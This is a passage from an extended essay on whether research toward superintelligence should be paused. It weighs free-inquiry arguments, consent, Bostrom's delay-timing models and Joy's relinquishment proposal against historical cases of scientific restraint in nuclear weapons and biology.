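With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. That threshold depends on how bad it is to be the only one that held back. If that outcome is worth −50 instead of 0, the country needs to be more than 86 per cent sure. Supporters of a race would choose something like −50, and Katzke and Futerman would find it hard to object, since they themselves treat being at a rival's mercy as a worst case.

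They also describe a case in which a government would race despite a danger to everyone. Suppose it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own machine, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, it will go ahead. Compton told Buck that he would have held back, because he thought the end of humanity was worse than defeat.

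*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In both papers, the outcome depends largely on what each government believes about its rivals, and in the 1940s those beliefs were badly wrong. Germany had given up on a wartime bomb more than two years before American agents searched the documents in Strasbourg.

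## Is research justified without ethical limits?

Most of the physicists at Los Alamos finished the bomb and left decisions about its use to the government. Many scientists have defended that arrangement on the principle of free inquiry, under which researchers choose their own questions and society decides what to do with the answers. Futurists who say that research towards superintelligence should continue rely partly on this principle and partly on the argument that every year of delay causes millions of deaths.

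### The case for free inquiry

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist turned philosopher, defended free inquiry on practical grounds in "The Republic of Science" (1962). He compared scientists to people putting together an enormous jigsaw puzzle. If one person directed the others, the group could work only as fast as that person could think. They do much better if everyone watches everyone else and adds a piece whenever a gap appears. Scientists do this by reading one another's results, and no central authority knows enough to do it for them.

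The Soviet politician Nikolai Bukharin disagreed with Polanyi. When they met in Moscow in 1935, Bukharin told him that pure science would disappear under socialism because scientists would choose to work on the problems of the Five-Year Plan. The Soviet state later backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Geneticists who opposed him lost their posts, and some died in prison.

Polanyi also argued that nobody can predict which research will be useful. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on BBC radio what practical uses the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded six months later. The story supports his claim that governments cannot steer science towards useful results, but it also means that scientists cannot promise their work is harmless.

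He explains how a community of scientists can discover things fastest, which matters only if the discoveries are worth having. His argument also fits AI companies poorly, because executives and investors choose much of what the researchers work on, and the companies keep many of their results secret.

Percy Bridgman, the physicist who had warned Bethe about underwater bomb tests, argued in "Scientists and Social Responsibility" (1947) that scientists are not morally responsible for what other people do with their discoveries. No one expects an iron miner to make sure none of his ore ends up in weapons. A scientist who tried to control every use of a discovery would have no time to discover anything, and society would lose the skill it values scientists for.

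Bridgman had not always followed this rule. In 1939 he announced in the journal *Science* that he would no longer discuss his experiments with citizens of totalitarian states, because their governments might misuse the results. His letter to Bethe is still consistent with the rule, because it concerned what the test itself might do. If the test set fire to the ocean, the physicists who ran it couldn't blame people who later used the research. Building a superintelligent machine is more like the underwater test than like mining, since the machine might do the damage without anyone misusing it.

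The common claim that knowledge is neutral applies to only part of AI research. A theorem about learning has no purpose, and people can use it well or badly. But AI research also produces working systems, and running one is an action with consequences, like running a reactor.

Freeman Dyson thought nobody had had the courage to say no to the bomb, but he opposed Joy's proposal to give up dangerous fields. He replied to Joy in the New York Review of Books with *The Future Needs Us!* (Dyson, 2003). According to *Weapons and Hope* in Issues in Science and Technology, Dyson acknowledged the dangers that alarmed Joy but thought Joy had failed to weigh the benefits against them. In the early stages of a new science, nobody can tell how large either will be. Dyson concluded that people should go ahead and deal with the dangers as they emerge.

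He cited the poet John Milton in support. In 1644 many members of Parliament wanted to control printing because they believed religious fanatics were using it to corrupt souls and overthrow the political order. In his pamphlet "Areopagitica", Milton admitted the danger and compared books to the dragon's teeth of Greek myth, which grew into armed men when sown. But he thought Parliament should punish harmful books after publication rather than require authors to get permission beforehand.

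Milton's case against censors applies well to research. A committee that approves projects in advance will make mistakes, and nobody will know what discoveries it prevented. But the alternative, punishing people afterwards, works only if the harm is limited. Parliament could find the printer of a dangerous book and burn the copies, but nobody would be left to punish the developers of a machine that had killed everyone. Dyson's plan to deal with dangers as they emerge would also fail in that case.

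Dyson's own example of responsible science also involved a limit on research itself. He praised biologists for assessing the dangers of genetic engineering and giving up some applications without holding back the science. But in 1974, leading biologists had asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments until they had worked out safeguards.

### Weizenbaum's two kinds of forbidden work

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote some of the software he later condemned. The Guardian's *'A certain danger lurks there'* (2023) describes how he left Nazi Germany with his Jewish family at 13 and became a professor at MIT. His program ELIZA, introduced in 1966, played a psychotherapist by applying simple rules to what the user typed. His secretary knew it was a program, but soon after she began typing to it, she asked him to leave the room.

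The Pentagon had paid for the project on which Weizenbaum developed ELIZA, and by 1969 it was giving MIT more money than it gave any other university. During the protests against the Vietnam War, he started thinking about the German scientists who had worked for the Nazis. He asked himself, "do I want to play that kind of role?"

*Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argues that computer scientists should renounce two kinds of work. The first is work that ought to disgust any civilised person, such as connecting an animal's visual system and brain to a computer. The book also puts in this category any plan to replace people with computers in roles that require respect, understanding and love, so it rejects computer psychotherapists. The second is work with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee, unless it meets a pressing human need that nothing else can readily meet.

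His example of the second kind was speech recognition. *And finally …*, a set of University of St Andrews lecture slides, lists his reasons. He thought such a system might cost too much even for a large hospital, while the Navy could use it to control ships by voice and governments to monitor telephone calls.

Disgust is an unreliable guide to which research is wrong. Many people were once disgusted by dissecting corpses and transplanting organs. Surgeons have since connected computers to the brains of paralysed people, who can use them to move a cursor or produce speech. The education writer Stephen Downes finds Weizenbaum eloquent on why science needs moral limits but weaker on how to choose them. Weizenbaum conceded that his judgements had "no moral force except on myself".

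The rule about irreversible side effects is more useful but also hard to apply. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, agreed that speech recognition might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible. But it might also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words. Lederberg said he did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in deciding which innovations were dangerous.

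Both men turned out to be right about speech recognition. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked show that the US National Security Agency uses it to make recorded conversations searchable. Speech recognition also writes captions for deaf people on cheap phones, so Weizenbaum was wrong to think that only rich institutions would have it. If researchers had followed his rule in 1976, they would have prevented both uses, and it is hard to say that the world would be better.

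John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", attacked Weizenbaum's book in a review. He saw nothing wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied that brain surgery also "cures" some mental disorders but does terrible harm. He feared that a patient treated by a machine would come to see himself as an object.

Evidence about cures cannot settle the disagreement between McCarthy and Weizenbaum. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College reported in 2025 that a chatbot therapist reduced depression and anxiety in a trial of 210 adults. McCarthy would have counted that as success, but Weizenbaum would have asked what the patients now thought a person was, which the trial did not try to measure.

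McCarthy also worried that Weizenbaum's morality would need a priesthood to interpret it. Weizenbaum answered that people do not need experts to tell them what is right. In 1978 he asked what limits "we, the people generally and scientists and engineers particularly" should place on computing (reprinted in Roughly Daily's *On the one hand the computer makes it possible in principle*, 2023). He wanted scientists to refuse some work, but he did not think they alone should set the limits.

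Weizenbaum thought technical thinking could crowd out moral thinking even in people who meant well. The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises one of his examples. A group of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam proposed that the military scatter large numbers of landmines instead. They did not oppose the bombing on moral grounds.

### Weizenbaum and Kurzweil on film

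Jens Schanze's documentary *Plug & Pray* (2010) contrasts Weizenbaum, who died during its production, with Kurzweil, who hopes to merge with machines and escape death. Weizenbaum tells an audience that "Man is not computable", and according to xirdalium's *plug & pray*, he keeps asking, "Do we need all this?" In *Plug and Pray*, a review for Video Librarian, Cassady writes that Weizenbaum seems like "a frail King Canute ordering back the sea" next to Kurzweil, and mentions Weizenbaum's unease about military funding of robotics.

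The comparison with Canute suggests that Weizenbaum was trying to stop something inevitable. Even if he was, that wouldn't make Kurzweil's future desirable. Weizenbaum's remark that people are not computable is riskier for his case, because engineers might prove it wrong. In 1976 he was more careful, writing that he saw no way to limit how intelligent a computer could become, though its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns. His question about need doesn't depend on what machines can do. Kurzweil can answer that people who are going to die might well need a technology that would save them.

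### Bad prophecies and the right to inquire

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas proposed that when the stakes are high enough, people should give more weight to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss. He argued that modern technology has effects that reach farther and last longer than anyone can foresee. People who wrongly believe a hopeful forecast may lose everything, which is worse than missing a benefit because they wrongly believed a gloomy one.

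Jonas made an exception for desperate situations, in which a leader may stake a nation's existence to save it from destruction. But he thought nobody may stake humanity's existence to make life better. A futurist might reply that superintelligence would be a rescue, because ageing kills almost everyone. Jonas would have disagreed, because humanity survives the deaths of individuals. He also thought mortality was partly a blessing, since it makes room for new people.

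The rule needs some way to exclude far-fetched prophecies, because people can imagine almost anything leading to disaster. It also gives no clear answer when there are prophecies of disaster on both sides. Superintelligence might kill everyone, but without it people might fail to stop an engineered plague. The rule works best when one option is clearly more dangerous than the other, but people often disagree about whether that is the case.

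The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that there is no unqualified right to inquire. Defenders of free inquiry often follow John Stuart Mill, who valued free discussion partly because it helps people choose how to live. Kitcher pointed out that some research may make this choice harder for other people, in which case Mill's reason for protecting free inquiry counts against doing the research.

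Kitcher's main example was research into whether race or sex affects natural ability. He argued that in a prejudiced society, people will treat weak evidence of inequality as strong, and the groups concerned will suffer. Evidence of equality, he thought, will change few minds. Researchers could therefore have a duty to leave such questions alone, in his view. But he opposed a legal ban, because many people would assume that the authorities were hiding an unwelcome truth.

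In Kitcher's example, the harm comes from what people believe about the results. A dangerous machine could do harm whatever anyone believed, so the connection between research and harm is more direct. But Kitcher could point to a long history of damage from claims about race and sex, while warnings about superintelligence rely much more on prediction.

Medical research already has ethical limits. In their 1947 judgment on Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners, American judges at Nuremberg set out ten principles, now called the Nuremberg Code. The first requires the voluntary consent of every subject. Others forbid risks that exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem, and experiments that researchers have reason to believe will kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps", where the researchers are also subjects. AI developers would face the danger of their own experiment, but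 so would more than eight billion other people.

Hardly anyone now thinks that the value of knowledge justifies every experiment. People disagree about where the limits should be, and whether rules designed for studies of a few hundred patients can apply to a technology that affects everyone.

### Risks to people who never agreed

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver approaching a bridge that is opening for a ship. The driver asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström observes that the driver at least asked his passengers, while the heads of AI companies have asked almost nobody.

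It is unclear what asking everybody would involve. No large project would go ahead if each person could veto it, but majority approval would expose some people to the risk against their will. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that majority approval should not count as informed consent, because the individual cannot opt out. Häggström accepts the point and asks instead for collective democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand.

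People already impose small risks on one another without asking, as when they drive near pedestrians or fly aircraft over houses. Hansson has suggested that this can be fair when everyone shares in a system of risks and benefits that works to each person's advantage. A superintelligence project might meet this condition if its benefits reached everyone. But drivers follow laws that the public can change, and they must carry insurance to compensate their victims, whereas human extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

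A small risk can also grow if developers take it repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a total extinction risk of up to 2 per cent from continued AI development, in return for its help against other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. After 35 releases at 2 per cent each, the chance of extinction would be more than 50 per cent.

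The strongest objection to requiring consent is that people have not consented to a delay either. A woman of 85 might accept a risk that her grandson would refuse, and a delay could take away her only chance of being saved. Moral tradition usually treats killing someone as worse than failing to save them, so researchers who decide not to build a machine have not wronged her. A government that forbids them to build it is harder to defend, because it is preventing a possible rescue.

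### What a year's delay costs

The investor Marc Andreessen ignored this distinction in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", where he wrote that preventing AI that could have saved lives is "a form of murder". A more careful version of the argument compares the expected deaths on each side.

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, or 0.73 per cent, die each year. Suppose that superintelligence would end all deaths. Postponing it for a year would then lead to 60 million deaths that it could have prevented. If the extra year of safety work reduced the chance of superintelligence killing everyone by 0.73 percentage points, it would save 60 million lives on average, as many as the delay would lose. Any larger reduction would make the delay worthwhile.

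This threshold depends on several assumptions.

| What the calculation counts | Cut in risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| People now alive, if the technology ends all deaths | 0.73 percentage points |
| People now alive, if it prevents half of all deaths | 0.37 percentage points |
| People now alive, if it adds 20 years to each life | 0.24 percentage points |
| 10 million billion future people as well | 0.0000006 percentage points |

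The third row counts years of life. Someone who dies during the delay misses 20 extra years, but if everyone died, each person would lose those 20 years plus the 40 or so that people have left on average. The last row uses a conservative estimate of how many people could still live on Earth, which Häggström takes from Bostrom.

Even among people now alive, the answer varies with age. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of dying in the next year, so waiting a year would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from the research by 0.1 percentage points. An 80-year-old has roughly a 5 per cent chance of dying and would need a reduction of about 5 points. These calculations consider only a person's own survival, and many 80-year-olds care more about their grandchildren.

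### Surgery or Russian roulette?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die. He prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, which critics often use.

He uses his simplest model to calculate whether launching superintelligence immediately would raise life expectancy. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If the technology kept everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. If it has a probability x of killing everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If the technology would extend the average only from 40 years to 60, launching would still raise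 life expectancy for any x below about 33 per cent.

These figures compare launching now with never launching. A second model allows people to wait while safety work reduces the risk. The best waiting time in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the model recommends launching at once.

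Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 2.5 per cent because a constant rate of 2.5 per cent gives people an average of 40 more years. But this is more than three times the share of people who now die each year, so it exaggerates how many people would die because of a short delay. The table shows the results of his formula at both rates, with his other assumptions unchanged.

| Risk today | Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Best delay if 2.5% die each year | Best delay if 0.73% die each year |
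|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 12 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

In the third row, the lower death rate lengthens the best delay from eight months to twelve years. The lower rate isn't exactly right either, because today's population will die faster as it ages. The best delay therefore lies between the two columns, probably closer to the longer one at first. Even so, the best delay in the model is never centuries long in these cases, and it is zero when the risk is low and falls slowly.

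The answer also depends on other assumptions. If people care less about distant years, they should wait longer, but if superintelligence would also make life much better, they should usually launch sooner. Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive once developers have a finished system to study, so he favours reaching that stage quickly and then pausing for months or a few years. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

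### When future generations count

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), because he counted everyone who might ever live. If people could settle other galaxies, each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion possible lives. He still considered reducing the risk of extinction more important than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny part of what is possible, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

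Many philosophers doubt that a person who never exists has lost anything. On their view, the break-even table shouldn't include its last row. Häggström has some sympathy with counting future people but now considers it an impractical detour. If AI might kill everybody alive by 2030, he sees no need to argue about people a million years from now.

Counting future people does not always favour delaying superintelligence. If other dangers, such as engineered diseases, have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year and superintelligence would remove them, a year's delay breaks even only if it cuts the AI risk by about 0.1 percentage points. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks,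 which is a reason not to leave the decision to a few ageing executives.

### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves out future generations, consent and most of what people want. He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

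Bostrom had acknowledged some of these limits. He introduced a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by saying that judging which timing was best overall would require considering other important factors. He had planned to analyse the interests of future people too, but set this aside because the paper was already long. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of the paper defends studying one part of morality at a time, since the interests of people now alive may be one component of a more plausible view.

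This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it doesn't answer the objection about consent. In a footnote, Bostrom writes that readers can treat the risk of extinction as the expected share of the population that dies. His simplest model would therefore also justify killing 96 per cent of people, chosen at random, so that the other 4 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, yet almost everyone would call the killing mass murder. Someone who rejects it believes that people have a right not to be killed for the benefit of others, and life expectancy alone can't show whether a gamble respects that right.

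The comparison with surgery has the same problem. A patient chooses the operation and risks only their own life, while the developers of superintelligence would risk everyone's lives and decide when to do so.

The argument against delay also assumes that people need superintelligence to defeat ageing. Bostrom says that if people became confident that other medical advances would reduce age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people now alive could still expect to see it. By his own reasoning, ordinary medical research could therefore make delay much less harmful.

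## Can dangerous research be given up or slowed?

The drawbacks of a delay matter only if someone can delay the research. In 2000 Bill Joy thought that people could still give up the technologies that threatened them most. Many futurists replied that this was impossible because someone would always continue developing them. Biologists have tried several times to hold back dangerous work, with mixed results. Since 2023 the argument has mostly been about AI.

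### What Joy proposed

By relinquishment Joy meant that people should hold back the most dangerous technologies, and that to do so they should stop seeking "certain kinds of knowledge". He had genetics, nanotechnology and robotics in mind, but he did not list the experiments he would forbid. He thought people could work out what to give up once they agreed on what they wanted. He can't have meant to abolish genetic engineering, because he thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took care.

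His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. Such weapons take enormous effort to develop, but once they exist, terrorists or hostile states can easily copy them, so the United States would have been creating a threat to itself.

Joy considered relinquishment difficult to verify, though not impossible. Inspection is harder when forbidden work resembles legitimate work. Nuclear tests release detectable radioactivity, but a laboratory developing a vaccine may look much like one developing a weapon. He wanted a verification system like the one for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as buildings. Companies would have to open their work to inspectors, presumably in return for new protection of their intellectual property. Scientists would adopt a code resembling the Hippocratic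 oath and report violations even at great personal sacrifice. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

The plan's weak point is that no inspection system for biological weapons existed. Governments had spent years negotiating one, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Joy wanted much of private industry to be covered by a system that governments could not agree on even for weapons. In *Manifest Technology*, a newspaper article about Joy's campaign, Dixon (2000) observed that Joy offered little practical advice beyond relinquishment.

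### Would a ban make things worse?

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that competition would defeat a ban even if every government was "in deadly fear" of the result. He also argued that competitors would build machines without built-in safety rules, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable.

This argument assumes that whoever breaks the ban benefits and that nobody can catch or stop them. Vinge defended only the first assumption, and his own view of superintelligence weakens it. He thought such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. A government that believed this would have little reason to build one, but it would still want every improvement short of superintelligence and might not know which was the last safe one.

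Kurzweil objected that a broad ban would sacrifice cures for cancer and other diseases, and that refusing to advance would be "economic suicide" for a company or a country. Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, told a committee of Congress that people have a "moral imperative" to keep pursuing knowledge because so much suffering remains. He also thought a broad ban was unworkable. For example, engineers in many industries are making things smaller for their own reasons, so a government could not stop nanotechnology by closing a single project. According to the magazine Reason, he called Joy's proposal "totalitarian".

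The objection that a ban on dangerous research would require a totalitarian state holds only if the ban covers things that ordinary people could do at home. Democracies already ban private ownership of plutonium and inspect chemical plants. Kurzweil wanted regulators to oversee the new technologies and police to use computer-assisted surveillance against their misuse, so he, like Joy, accepted some loss of privacy.

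Kurzweil also predicted that a ban would drive the research underground, where terrorists would have a monopoly on the expertise. This is a serious problem for work that needs only a small laboratory, but less so for work that needs a chip factory or a data centre, which are hard to hide. He wrote that underground development would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation". That may be true, but secrecy would still impede it, because people working in secret can't recruit openly or learn from rivals' publications, and they find it harder to raise money.

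Max More, the philosopher who led the Extropians, called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling" in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He said six billion people would never agree to it, and that even nuclear weapons had spread, although they were terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He argued that if only responsible people held back, they would disarm themselves. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster, so that they would have defences when less careful people caught up.

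More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and might bring eternal life. He thought Joy had similarly biased the comparison by making relinquishment seem to require little sacrifice and be likely to work. The chance of success matters a great deal. Suppose a line of research has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, a successful ban would remove this risk, and a failed ban would raise it to 12 per cent by leaving the work to careless people. Attempting the ban then reduces the risk if its chance of success is better than one in six. If a failed ban would raise the risk to 20 per cent, the chance of success must be better than one in two.

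More put the chance of a successful global ban at "practically zero". But nuclear weapons are a poor example for his argument, because far fewer countries have built them than could have. He added that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's odds, because he found mere survival ethically inadequate. However, the risk of continuing the research would also fall on people who disagree with him about that.

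### Where Joy and Kurzweil agree

Kurzweil supported a "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would give up particular dangerous technologies within a field rather than the whole field. His example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organisation that Eric Drexler founded. Under it, engineers would not build devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment, but could still build other tiny machines. Max More accepted such limits if they were voluntary, though he expected less cautious developers to ignore them.

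Kurzweil said that if he and Joy disagreed, it was about "granularity", meaning how broad the forbidden areas of research should be. Joy never specified this, so they may have disagreed less than their readers supposed.

Five years later, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) objected in a joint New York Times article, *A recipe for destruction*, to the US government putting the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus on the internet. Scientists had reconstructed the virus, which killed about 50 million people. A post by the Foresight Institute quotes the article's call for "international agreements by scientific organizations to limit such publications". According to a copy on the mailing list Politech, Kurzweil and Joy thought scientists could still publish specific findings, such as a mutation that might help explain why the virus was so deadly, without the complete recipe. They also wanted a new Manhattan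 Project to develop defences against viruses. The article shows that Kurzweil had accepted a limit on knowledge itself and that Joy was now asking for one narrow enough to define exactly.

Even this small limit was hard to impose. The 1918 genome stayed public. In 2011 two research teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and an American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods. But public-health scientists in other countries had reason to want the methods, and nobody had a system for sharing them only with suitable people. The board reversed its advice, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. The researchers voluntarily stopped the experiments for about a year, then resumed them.

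### Does society steer technology?

John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had overlooked people's responses to new technology in his forecast. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they recalled that 1950s futurists, considering only the technology, had expected a small nuclear power plant in every home. Environmentalists, regulators, worried neighbours of Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, and treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons then slowed nuclear power "to a crawl".

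Brown and Duguid saw the same thing happening to genetically modified crops, which had seemed unstoppable a year before. Consumers boycotted the products, the agricultural company Cargill faced protests against its patents, and its competitor Monsanto suspended research on sterile seeds. They also complained that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating all the later steps towards a technology as trivial once somebody has taken the first. In *Don't Count Society Out*, a later version of the reply, Brown and Duguid (2001) blame tunnel vision for making a future driven by technology seem unavoidable.

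Their examples are good evidence against inevitability, but they aren't very reassuring. The public does not reliably oppose the most dangerous technologies. Public pressure slowed nuclear power, which has killed far fewer people than coal for the same amount of electricity. Opposition also varies by region. Most European countries still grow almost no genetically modified crops, while farmers in North and South America plant them on a vast scale. Stopping a technology in one region protects that region from local harm, but not from a pandemic or a superintelligent machine originating elsewhere.

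Society also needs time to react. Brown and Duguid were relaxed about robots because computer science seemed about as far as ever from a machine with the language skills, learning ability or common sense of a five-year-old. Language models have since made at least the part about language out of date. Opposition to nuclear power grew over decades, as people learned from accidents what could go wrong. People would not have that time if a technology improved within months, or if its first big accident left no chance to respond.

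Brown and Duguid's most interesting idea is the "self-unfulfilling" prophecy, a warning that helps to prevent what it predicts. Their examples are Thomas Malthus, who warned in about 1800 that population would outgrow the food supply, and H. G. Wells, who warned a century later that technology would crush society. The Malthus example is doubtful, because farmers did not raise their yields in response to his warning. The millennium bug is a better example. Programmers warned that many computers would misread the year 2000, companies spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. Many people then concluded that the warning had been exaggerated, which shows how hard it is to tell a false alarm from a useful warning.

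### A belief that can make itself true

Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University, argue that if enough people believe nothing can stop AGI, they may help to bring it about. They distinguish people who think AI will probably transform society from people who think it certainly will. They argue that to be certain, someone must be sure that machines can be intelligent and we would recognise it, that the long-term patterns of history will persist, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only 51 per cent sure of all three.

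People who are certain that AGI is inevitable have a strong motive to build it first. Fisher and Severini trace this idea to Vinge, whose 1993 paper added competition to the usual reasons for expecting a singularity. They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

The trust dilemma from the comparison with the atomic bomb shows how a belief that AGI is inevitable could become self-fulfilling. With the numbers used there, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. A government that considers AGI inevitable puts that chance near zero, so it races. The rival sees this and races too. If both governments had started from 20 per cent, both would have held back. Only their initial beliefs differ between the two cases, and in each case the outcome makes those beliefs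 look correct.

However, belief cannot make an impossible technology work. Between 1946 and 1961 the United States spent about $1 billion on a nuclear-powered bomber, and towards the end American newspapers and magazines carried false reports that a Soviet one was already flying. Neither country put such a bomber into service. Fisher and Severini do not measure how much the belief in inevitability speeds up AI. Even if everyone thought AGI was merely possible, companies would still want profits and researchers would still be curious.

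Jaron Lanier argues that treating technology as if it developed on its own is a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people then stop taking responsibility for what it does. This is a fair criticism of executives who describe AI as unstoppable even though they decide how much to spend on it.

A person can reject inevitability without supporting Joy's plan. In *Open the Future*, written for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the futurist Jamais Cascio says that technological development "isn't a law of the universe" and that people should choose the future they want. But he also opposes attempts to prevent a singularity, because he thinks bans give control of powerful technologies to secretive government agencies and global corporations.

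Part of the disagreement is about what "inevitable" means. It can mean that somebody will build a technology eventually, which is almost impossible to disprove, or that the technology will arrive at about the same time whatever anyone does. Every successful delay counts against the second, much stronger claim.

### Restraint in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. Historians know of no one who broke this moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced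 it with safety rules. Riskier experiments required better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the scientists ruled out a few experiments altogether.

The pause required little sacrifice because it lasted only about seven months. The field was small, its leaders had proposed the pause themselves, most American laboratories depended on the same public funding agency, and hardly any companies were involved. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda, which made agreement easier but left out the people most likely to use the methods deliberately for harm.

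President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned them for every country that joined, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked on agents such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

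The Soviet Union's secret violation of the ban is the best historical support for Vinge, and former participants have said that Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating too. But the American record counts against him, because the United States gave up its weapons first and did not return to making them, even when it suspected the Soviet Union. Giving them up was easy for a country with nuclear weapons, and its generals doubted the value of a weapon that acts slowly and depends on the wind. Joy's example therefore shows that a country can give up a weapon it doesn't much need, but leaves open whether a country will give up one it considers decisive.

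Restraint has worked better with human cloning. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many people expected a cloned baby within a few years, but nobody has produced credible evidence of one. The United States has never passed a federal ban, so the law doesn't fully explain this. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and similar failures in people would mean miscarriages and sick children. Few parents want a clone, and clones have no military use. Chinese scientists cloned two monkeys in 2018, which suggests that restraint has lasted even as human cloning has become technically easier.

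One person was enough to break the restraint on heritable gene editing, which changes DNA that children will pass on. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use the method in pregnancies before scientists had shown it to be safe and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to protect them from HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans but raised no public alarm, although Joy's code of conduct would have required them to. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

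The punishment seems to have discouraged imitators, but the financial pressure against restraint is growing. In 2025 the company Preventive said it had raised about $30 million for research on correcting disease genes in embryos, and its reported investors included Sam Altman. The company says it will not start pregnancies unless the method proves safe, but when investors expect a product, waiting loses someone money.

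The most recent case concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many molecules of life have a mirror image, like left and right hands, and natural organisms use only one version of their main building blocks. Mirror bacteria would be made entirely from the reversed versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating them. Immune systems and natural predators recognise molecules partly by shape, so they might fail to stop such bacteria from spreading among people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells themselves. The group wanted research on individual mirror molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs, to continue.

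This is almost exactly the fine-grained relinquishment Kurzweil described, in which scientists give up one dangerous thing and keep most of the benefit. It should also be easier to maintain than most bans, because nobody sells mirror bacteria, an army that released them would endanger its own country, and creating them would probably take many skilled people at least a decade. It could become harder to maintain if the work becomes cheap.

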